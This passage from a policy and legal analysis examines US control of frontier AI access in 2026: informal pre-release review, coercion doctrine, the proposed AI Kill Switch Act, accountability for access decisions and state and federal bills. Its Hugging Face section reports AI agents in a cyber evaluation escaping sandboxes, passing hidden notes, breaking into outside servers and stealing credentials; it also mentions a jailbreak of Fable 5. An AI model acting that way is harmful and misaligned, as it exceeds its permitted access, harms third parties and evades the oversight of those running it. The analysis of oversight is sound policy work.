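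The evidence supports a narrower claim than the critics make. In 2026 the leading developers of closed models had strong reasons to seek the government's agreement before a major release, and at least one waited for it. The same isn't true of developers of open-weight models, or of companies whose models are too weak to be covered. No developer seems to have launched a covered model without review. If one did and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence against the critics.

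Calling the review a licence may also make it sound more orderly than it is, because formal licensing systems usually give applicants protections that the current arrangement lacks.

| | Typical licensing system | Review of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Release without permission | Unlawful | Lawful, but may bring an export order |
| Standard to meet | Published | Classified threshold and unpublished framework |
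| Time limit | Often set in law | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model; none in the order for the stage after that |
| Reasons for a refusal | Usually required | Not required by the order |
| Challenge | Usually an appeal or court review | The order creates no right to sue |

A company might therefore prefer a real licence. It would face a legal duty, but it would also know the standard and could challenge a refusal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Center objects mainly to a president having this power without disclosure or court review.

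### Where persuasion becomes coercion

US officials may try to persuade a company, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech they couldn't lawfully ban. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers followed up with visits. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Court held that its notices amounted to unlawful censorship because distributors reasonably took them as threats.

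In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to a New York financial regulator. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that the regulator had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the case to proceed. The test is whether, in context, someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts often consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

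These factors conflict for GPT-5.6. OpenAI described a request, not an order. The two White House offices that made it have no power to restrict exports, but Lutnick, who had just used that power against Anthropic, took part in the later talks. OpenAI was unhappy but called its decision voluntary. No public evidence shows that anyone mentioned consequences to the company, although *Vullo* doesn't require an explicit threat. A lawsuit could reveal private messages that settle the matter.

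Such a lawsuit would face other obstacles. Courts haven't decided whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. If it doesn't, these cases offer little help, and a company would have to argue that officials had exceeded their legal authority. The government could reply that a request isn't a decision a court can review. OpenAI is also an unlikely plaintiff because it needs the government's goodwill for its next release.

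A customer without access would have an even harder case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose social media posts had been removed sued officials who had pressed the platforms to act. The Supreme Court dismissed the claims without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone, because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and the plaintiffs couldn't show that the pressure had caused their injuries. A security firm that wasn't among the first 20 users of GPT-5.6 would likewise have to show that the government had kept it off the list, while OpenAI could say it had chosen the partners itself.

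## Proposed emergency shutdown powers

In 2026 the US government influenced access through requests and through export controls that Congress hadn't written for AI. Some members of Congress want to give the government a power designed for AI emergencies. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

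### What the bill would require

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such systems to others, for example through an API, and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year.

The computing threshold depends on market prices, not on what the developer paid. If a developer used 40 million hours of chip time when cloud companies charged $3 an hour, the computing would count as $120 million, even if the developer owned its chips and spent half as much. At $2 an hour, the same computing would count as $80 million. The Secretary would update both thresholds within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so the department could correct for falling prices.

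Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

1. Stop the model from producing outputs.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky.
4. Shut the system down.

Developers of hosted models can already do much of this, as Anthropic showed in June. The bill would make this a legal duty. It wouldn't require companies to practise a shutdown, although the department could add drills to its rules.

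The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require milder measures, which the bill calls a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The rules don't have to include these measures. If they did, a company could slow a model down, limit its computing power or disable one capability before suspending the whole system. It could also move customers' operations to a backup system or an earlier version. If a model started misusing a tool that runs commands on other computers, for example, the company could disable the tool and leave the model able to summarise documents.

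### Orders, appeals and fines

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and notify users where practicable. The department would then check that the company had complied and report to Congress.

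Some supporters describe a broader power than the bill grants. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in the part on graduated measures. An emergency order can be issued only after an incident on the bill's list, though some of these are warning signs that needn't have hurt anyone.

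Suppose the Secretary orders a company to shut down a model at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. The order has no expiry date. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off while the request is pending. If the company asks at the last moment, the department has until the following Monday, 8 March, to answer. If it doesn't, the request counts as refused. The company also has until 30 April to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, and the bill doesn't require it to wait for the department's answer first. Federal courts can usually suspend an order during a case, though the bill doesn't address this.

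A company that defied the order for the full week would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $140 million in total. This threat is more serious for smaller companies. One that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its covered systems, so the daily fine would be almost 15 times that revenue. A large developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns about $137 million a day, so a week of fines would cost it roughly one day's sales. If the banned model brought in more than 15% of that revenue, the developer would lose more in sales by obeying the order than it would pay in fines by defying it.

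The department could fine a company only after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, and a company that disobeyed a judge would face much worse consequences than the fine. The fines would put most pressure on the smallest companies the bill covers, while the largest would have more reason to fear a court order.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

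Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents, able to run commands and take many steps on their own. They were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without open internet access. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

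The problem began in May, during training runs for several research models. Agents could install software through an internal server, and they found they could also use it to leave each other notes and reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the managers who later handled the incident didn't understand its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. OpenAI's technical report says responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the company didn't need to stop it. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July.

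By the next day the agents had found another way onto the internet. Many were stuck on exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so they looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of its servers, stole credentials and copied some private data, but none of this improved their scores.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. The company had detected it largely with its own AI, but at first couldn't tell which model was responsible or whether that model was hosted or open-weight, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI received another alarm on 19 July, began stopping the tests, and connected its agents to the intrusion the next day.

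Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So their analysis doesn't independently check the decision to let the test continue in June.

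### Which incidents would count

Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face intrusion and the June dispute over Anthropic's models, when Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill's definitions don't clearly support this. They cover four kinds of incident, all of which must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

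| Covered incident | June jailbreak of Fable 5 | July intrusion into Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No | No sign of this |
| The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage | No | No harm on this scale reported |
| The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | Arguable, since agents used unauthorised channels |
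| Loss of control: the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend | Only on a very literal reading | The best fit, if the testing exclusion doesn't apply |

The June jailbreak hurt nobody, and nobody had tried to shut Fable 5 down. The government could argue that the model pursued a goal Anthropic didn't intend when it wrote an exploit for Amazon's researchers, which would literally count as a loss of control. But the bill's examples include a model subverting its monitoring or gaining access to its own weights, whereas Fable 5 did what its users asked. The testing exclusion might also apply, because Amazon's researchers were probing the model for weaknesses.

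If a criminal used a similar jailbreak to cause $100 million in damage, the government would have a much better case, but only after the damage. Homeland Security couldn't fix this itself, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and systems but not of covered incidents. Congress would have to add serious safeguard failures to the definition of covered incidents if it wanted the new power to replace export controls in a case like Anthropic's.

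The Hugging Face case is harder. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing, because the agents broke in while working on ExploitGym exercises. It could add that they were pursuing their assigned goal of solving the exercises, but by means it hadn't intended. It might also say that the bill doesn't apply to the research model, which it had never offered to customers.

The government could reply that the test ended once the agents left the sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Hugging Face's servers weren't part of one, and nobody had authorised a test on them. Some agents also stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access and credentials for the group, which looks much more like an unintended goal.

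The argument about unreleased models is weaker than it looks. If the revenue test applied to each model separately, even a model that sold very well would be exempt during its first calendar year, because it would have had no sales the year before. Applying the test to all of a company's covered systems together makes more sense, and would make OpenAI a covered company. But the bill doesn't specify that the test works this way, and Broadband Breakfast interprets the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties.

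The government has the better argument about the intrusion, since an exclusion for controlled tests shouldn't protect a company whose test has escaped its control. The exclusion is more likely to cover the agents' activity in late June, when they were still inside OpenAI's systems during an evaluation. The events in May happened during training, which isn't obviously testing. Whether the exclusion covers these earlier events matters because an order in May or June might have prevented the intrusion, and after 13 July it was too late to do so.

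Even under the government's reading, officials would have struggled to act in time. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and OpenAI's managers didn't recognise what had happened in May. When Hugging Face disclosed the incident, nobody outside OpenAI knew which company to send an order to. By the time OpenAI made the connection, it was already stopping the tests. Better monitoring in June would have helped more than an emergency order in July. The bill requires companies to be able to stop a model, but includes much less on how they would detect the need to stop it.

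### What a shutdown can't reach

Turning off a model doesn't undo what it has already done. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. The agents had also left stolen credentials with outside services. Anyone who found credentials that still worked could use them after the model was off.

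A company may also take time to find every copy of its own model. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work using the family of research models involved. It later discovered another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The process took more than a week, even though OpenAI wanted to stop the models and controlled the computers they ran on. The bill's requirement that companies maintain a shutdown capability would be more useful if they also had to keep a complete list of where their models run.

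The bill's shutdown power would cover only the copies of a model that a company controls. Homeland Security could order a cloud company that met the revenue threshold to stop offering an open-weight model, but the order wouldn't affect downloaded copies. If someone had stolen a hosted model's weights, shutting down the official version would cut off lawful users but not the thief.

The bill doesn't exclude foreign companies, and the department could investigate abroad where the law allowed. But a company with no staff or property in the United States could ignore the fines. Even if the government blocked Americans from using the company's service, someone abroad could still use the same model to attack an American hospital.

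These limits will matter more as other developers catch up. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the capabilities of the models in the July incident. Lieu responds in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that advanced closed-weight models are already breaking into other companies. That is a good reason to start with the models a switch can reach, but the power would be most useful in the months before similar open-weight models appear.

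### Sudden loss and fallback systems

A shutdown can also harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records for doctors. If the model is shut down overnight, the doctors can read the records themselves, but they will see fewer patients or miss details. A bank that uses a model to review suspicious payments might have to choose between delaying thousands of legitimate payments and letting more fraud through. The damage depends on how much work the model does and how many people still know how to do it themselves.

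An emergency shutdown could take a model away from cyber defenders when they need it most. If criminals were using a model to attack power companies, shutting it down would also stop the companies' security teams from using it. Suspending the attackers' accounts would be much better if the developer could identify those accounts. A complete shutdown makes more sense when the model itself is out of control, or when attackers open new accounts faster than the developer can close them.

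Hugging Face's experience shows both the problem and a possible solution. When it tried to analyse the July attack with leading models, their safeguards blocked the work, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports. It was able to use Zhipu's GLM instead because it had the skills and equipment to run open-source models itself, which many hospitals and small banks lack. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

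An earlier version of the same model is the easiest replacement, because the customer's software already works with it. In June, Anthropic's customers could switch from Fable 5 to its other models. But an earlier version may have the same flaw, and customers can't use it if the order covers everything the developer offers. A model from another company avoids that problem, but customers have to test it in advance because it may respond differently to the same instructions. The other company may also lack the computing power to take on thousands of new customers overnight.

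An open-weight model on the customer's own hardware would keep working whatever happened to the developers, but the customer would have to buy and maintain the equipment. For the most important tasks, a hospital also needs a procedure that staff can follow without AI and have practised. A backup that nobody has tried may fail for a simple reason, such as an expired password.

The bill only partly addresses the risk to essential services, because its section on emergency orders mentions neither backup systems nor critical infrastructure. The company would notify users after receiving the order, so a hospital might get the message as its system stopped working. A better rule would require the Secretary to delay or narrow an order for essential services when the danger allowed it.

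### Arguments for and against the bill

The best argument for the bill is that the government already cuts off models using laws poorly suited to the purpose, as it did in June with an export order that was nearly impossible to challenge in court. The bill would improve on this by requiring the Secretary to identify a covered incident, act proportionately, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company sued. However, officials who wanted to avoid a judge could still use export controls, because the bill doesn't prevent it.

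Supporters also argue that a reliable shutdown would make AI easier to sell. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares the bill to brakes that let cars go fast, and expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers in riskier fields. He may be right, but a company that expected that advantage would have a reason to build the controls without a law. The case for legislation is stronger where the danger falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, which wasn't OpenAI's customer in the test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it.

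Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As described, the question was about requiring companies to have this capability, so the result doesn't show that the same voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when companies use it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also criticised the June order, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says officials are far more likely to misuse the power or create unexpected problems. The July timeline supports his doubt about speed, but it doesn't show that the power would be useless in a longer emergency, such as one in which a company knew its model was causing harm and refused to stop it.

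His worry about misuse also has some basis in the text. Only one of the four kinds of covered incident has a minimum level of harm. A model that hid a minor action from its monitoring software might qualify, and AI companies already report such behaviour in tests. An official with a grudge against a company could look for an example in ordinary use and call it a covered incident. The proportionality requirement should prevent a full shutdown over something trivial, but the company might lose several days of business before a court agreed that the shutdown was disproportionate.

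Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop trying to do better. Any minimum standard can have this effect, but OpenAI was free to compete on safety in June and its staff still let the test continue. A legal minimum with clear rules on when to stop a test might have changed that decision, but the bill currently lacks such rules.

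### Prospects in Congress

Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will have more influence by then, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. Moran co-chairs a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

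Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several rivals to the bill, including the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists a kill switch among the leading ideas but reports no clear consensus, as of early December, on what a final law should contain.

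President Trump is a larger obstacle, since he has resisted measures that might slow the industry. Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

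## Who answers when access is granted, refused or withdrawn

The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company challenge a shutdown order in court, but most people hurt by access decisions don't run AI companies. An approved user might use a model to attack a hospital, or a business might lose the model its product depends on. Who has to answer to the people harmed depends mainly on contracts and on general laws much older than these models.

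### Five tests of accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a legislature or a board. The forum can question the actor's account of its conduct and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Openness alone doesn't meet this definition. When Anthropic publishes the conditions for its Cyber Verification Program, applicants learn what they need to qualify, but nobody outside the company gains the power to question how it applies those conditions.

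Bovens's definition suggests four tests for an access decision, and the position of the person harmed adds another, the fourth in this list:

1. Can people identify who made the decision?
2. Did the decider give reasons specific enough to dispute?
3. Can someone independent of the decider review the decision?
4. Can the person harmed get a remedy, such as restored access or compensation?
5. Does the decider face a penalty for a bad decision?

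Whether there is a remedy should be assessed separately from whether there is punishment, because a body such as a court or regulator can punish whoever made a decision without helping anyone affected by it. For instance, a fine paid to the government doesn't reopen a customer's account.

The table shows how the tests apply to four cases under US law. The third is OpenAI's dispute with the coding tool Cursor, and the fourth is the June export order against Anthropic.

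| Test | A vetted user causes harm | A company refuses a legitimate applicant | A company drops a customer | A government order cuts off everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable decider | Partly: the company, but not the staff who approved the user | Partly: the company, but not the staff or system that refused | Yes: OpenAI | Yes: the commerce secretary |
| Stated reasons | Only if a lawsuit brings them out | General criteria, often with no individual explanation | Yes, but by choice | A category of risk, without evidence |
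| Independent reviewer | A court, if the victim sues | Usually none | A court, mainly on whether the company followed the contract | A court with very limited powers |
| Remedy for the person harmed | Damages from the attacker, and from the company if it was negligent | Another application to the same company | Notice; limited damages if the company broke the contract | Almost none for lost business |
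| Penalty for the decider | Possible damages | None, unless the refusal broke another law | Lost revenue and goodwill | Mostly political |

### When a vetted user causes harm

Suppose a testing firm has access to a restricted model, and one of its employees uses it to break into a hospital's computers and destroy patient records. The employee has committed a crime and the hospital can sue them, but one person is unlikely to be able to pay for the damage, so the hospital's lawyers would also consider suing the AI company.

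The hospital has no contract with the AI company, so it would probably sue for negligence. It would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm through that failure. The duty would be hard to establish, because US courts don't usually hold a business responsible for other people's crimes. One exception is negligent entrustment, which applies when someone hands over a dangerous object, such as a gun or a car, to a person they should know is likely to misuse it. A trusted access programme resembles this more than ordinary software sales do, since the company examined the user and then removed safeguards for them. But courts developed the rule for physical objects and might not extend it to a hosted service.

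If the court did find a duty, the case would depend on what the company knew. A company that ignored two weeks of alerts about the account would be in a much worse position than one deceived by an excellent forgery. A company that skipped the checks in its own published vetting rules would also struggle to argue that it acted reasonably. The company could contest causation by arguing that the attacker would have succeeded with an open-weight model anyway.

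Many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a patient injured when the hospital's systems failed would have a better claim than a supplier who lost a week's orders. The AI company's contract with the testing firm probably limits what the firm can claim, but those limits don't bind the patient, who never agreed to them.

Accountability is therefore better in this case than in the other three, at least in principle. A court can demand documents, question the staff who approved the user and award damages. But the victim has to pay for a long lawsuit, in which the law is unsettled, before learning why the company trusted the attacker.

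### When a company refuses a legitimate applicant

A refused applicant has no contract to enforce, and US law generally lets private businesses choose their customers. AI companies also have no general duty to explain a refusal, whereas the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a bank that turns down a loan application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. OpenAI's support staff can't explain the checks behind a failed verification, so someone refused access to a cybersecurity model may learn less about the reasons than someone refused a loan.

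A company can have a legitimate reason to keep its explanation secret, because the details could teach an attacker how to pass next time. But this justifies hiding fraud signals, such as a suspicious device, more than a missing certificate. The company could safely disclose reasons such as a missing certificate and have a different employee review decisions based on fraud signals. That would correct some mistakes, though it would not be independent review.

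Discrimination law offers a narrow way to challenge a refusal. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act bars businesses from discriminating on grounds that include race, national origin, citizenship and immigration status. In *White v. Square* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that a person who visits a business's website intending to use its services, and finds terms that bar them from doing so, can sue without first signing up. If an AI company refused a researcher in California because of her citizenship, she might be able to sue under this law. The company could reply that federal law or a security risk required the distinction. She would have no such claim if the company refused her because she lacked a business registration.

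### How OpenAI dropped Cursor and took it back

Cursor is a popular coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and wouldn't provide it with future models, including Astra.

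OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited period in which to cancel after a change of ownership. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX has since absorbed both companies. OpenAI also wrote that advancing capabilities gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra.

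These reasons are unusually specific, and others can check them. But they concern the buyer's record rather than Cursor's, which OpenAI praised. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since it sells a competing coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a means of competition. OpenAI would have sent the same letter whether it sincerely worried about misuse or wanted to weaken a rival, and no independent reviewer was responsible for determining its motive.

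Programmers who used Cursor had 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. IDC noted that they could still connect supported OpenAI models to Cursor with their own API keys, so they would have lost a convenient option but not all access. European law gave them little extra help. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whom a provider drops.

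OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. On 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and to add Astra. A Reuters report, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), says the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* says OpenAI didn't explain why it changed its mind. It relays unconfirmed suggestions from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data centre customer.

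If the new protections solve the problem OpenAI described, the withdrawal notice was a reasonable way to get them. Outsiders can't judge whether they do without seeing the terms. The outcome is also weak evidence of what would happen to a small customer, because SpaceX had much more to offer OpenAI than a ten-person security firm would.

### What contracts and competition law allow

A small firm in Cursor's position would first look at its contract. If the AI company has a right to cancel and gives the required notice, the firm usually has no claim, even if the reason for cancelling was poor. Many states require a business to use its discretion under a contract in good faith, but judges rarely use that duty to override a clear right to cancel.

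A firm can claim damages if the AI company breaks the contract, for example by cutting off access early. But business software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and limit damages to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If a security firm paid $60,000 for a model and lost a $2 million client when its access ended, it could recover at most $60,000 under such a clause, and perhaps much less. Courts in many states refuse to apply these limits to fraud or deliberate harm, but the firm would still bear most of the loss if the AI company made an honest mistake.

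Competition law is the other possibility. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a business can generally choose whom it deals with, unless it is trying to create or maintain a monopoly. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen ended a joint ticket it had long sold with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell lift tickets to that owner even at full price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up profitable business to weaken a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen* as at or near the outer limit of liability.

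Cursor resembled the smaller ski company in that OpenAI had worked with it for nearly four years before giving notice. But Cursor would have had to show that OpenAI had monopoly power, or was close to getting it, which is difficult while Anthropic and Google sell comparable models. OpenAI could also point to a plausible reason unrelated to competition. A start-up that never had access would have an even weaker case, because it couldn't show that the AI company had ended a profitable relationship.

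The law would be much stricter if two AI companies agreed to refuse the same customer. EU law is also somewhat stricter about a dominant company acting alone. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company that has built a platform for outside developers may break the law by refusing one of them, even if the developer could manage without the platform. The company can still refuse for a good reason, such as security. A similar argument might work against a dominant AI company that sells its models through an API, but the customer would first have to prove that the company is dominant.

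### When a government order cuts off everyone

The June order did better than a refused application on the first test, because Lutnick signed it. It did badly on the others, because the letter gave little explanation and export-control law left courts almost no room to review the order.

Compensation would have been even harder to get. Nobody can sue the US government for money unless Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits some claims for negligence by officials, but it excludes claims over discretionary policy decisions and interference with contracts, and those exclusions cover most of what Anthropic's customers lost. Suing Lutnick personally would be no easier, because the Supreme Court has become very reluctant to allow damages claims against federal officials that no statute authorizes.

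The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, but this wouldn't help most customers either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel, and the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Court denied compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A business that lost Fable 5 in June was in a similar position. It probably couldn't recover from Anthropic either, because commercial contracts often excuse a supplier when the government forbids it to perform.

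An undated Cato Institute essay argues that the executive can take a model off the market without publishing its reasons, meeting any threshold or facing an appeal. It concludes that a company can't get a court to examine the decision. The essay's account of executive power fits the June order well, but its conclusion goes too far. A California court suspended one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic in the same month the defence secretary signed it. Courts can act within weeks if the law the government used allows them to, so a company's chance of a prompt review depends more on that law than on how fast judges work.

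### What state laws require

Several states have written safety laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

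SB 53 affects access in two small ways. A developer releasing a new frontier model must publish any general restrictions on the model's use and provide a way for people to contact the developer. An applicant can therefore read the rules and send a complaint, but the developer has no duty to answer or to explain an individual refusal.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

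Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as a frontier model safety bill, so it covers how developers manage danger, not how they treat customers. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, is more relevant to the hospital. It proposed independent bodies that would certify AI developers, and early versions would have helped certified developers defend themselves against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Certification might have caught weak vetting before an attack, but it would also have made compensation harder to win afterwards.

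None of these laws gives a refused applicant or a dropped customer a right to an explanation, a review or restored access. Legislators were worried about catastrophes, so they understandably focused on protecting the public from injuries that models might cause. A developer can therefore comply fully while refusing every small firm that applies.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create similar duties nationally. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. A developer would have to publish a risk framework and pay for an annual audit of whether it followed the framework. Auditors would get access to the records, systems and staff they reasonably needed, whereas OpenAI's embedded assessors currently have to negotiate their access. The largest developers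 would also need continuing assessments from an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

These assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. They might well examine a trusted access programme, because poor vetting raises the risk of a disaster. If they found a company admitting dangerous users, they could recommend changes and report the problem to the government. A company that wrongly refused thousands of honest defenders would be much less likely to hear from the assessors, since those refusals rarely create a catastrophic risk. This oversight would therefore push companies towards stricter vetting, even when more precise vetting would be better.

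Under the part on emergency orders, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An order could apply to particular people, uses or channels. For example, the secretary could block new accounts while letting hospitals keep theirs.

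The order would pass several of the tests that the June letter failed. It would have to describe the dangerous circumstances and the conditions for lifting the order. A final order would need a written finding of fact, which the secretary would publish with any necessary redactions. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence.

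Court review would come late, however. Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2027 and the developer asks for a hearing on the last permitted day, 11 March. The secretary then has until 10 April to decide. Until the secretary issues a final order, courts can review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If no final order follows, the provisional order lapses on 15 April, and a judge might never consider whether the evidence justified it. The June order lasted 18 days, so a similar one could begin and end within this period.

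The developer is also the only party that can ask for a hearing or apply to have an order lifted. The bill doesn't clearly rule out a customer suing over a final order, but by then the customer might have been without the model for weeks.

Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only lawful way for officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any attempt to avoid the procedure. The protection is valuable, but it depends on the reason officials give for the restriction. Lutnick's June letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could argue that this falls outside the Act and use export controls again.

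Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. That would threaten much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November, Trahan outlined changes that would let stricter state laws survive, but she did not release the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

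### Board committees and the White House Accord

Companies have also accepted some oversight voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* shows that this is the same document as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

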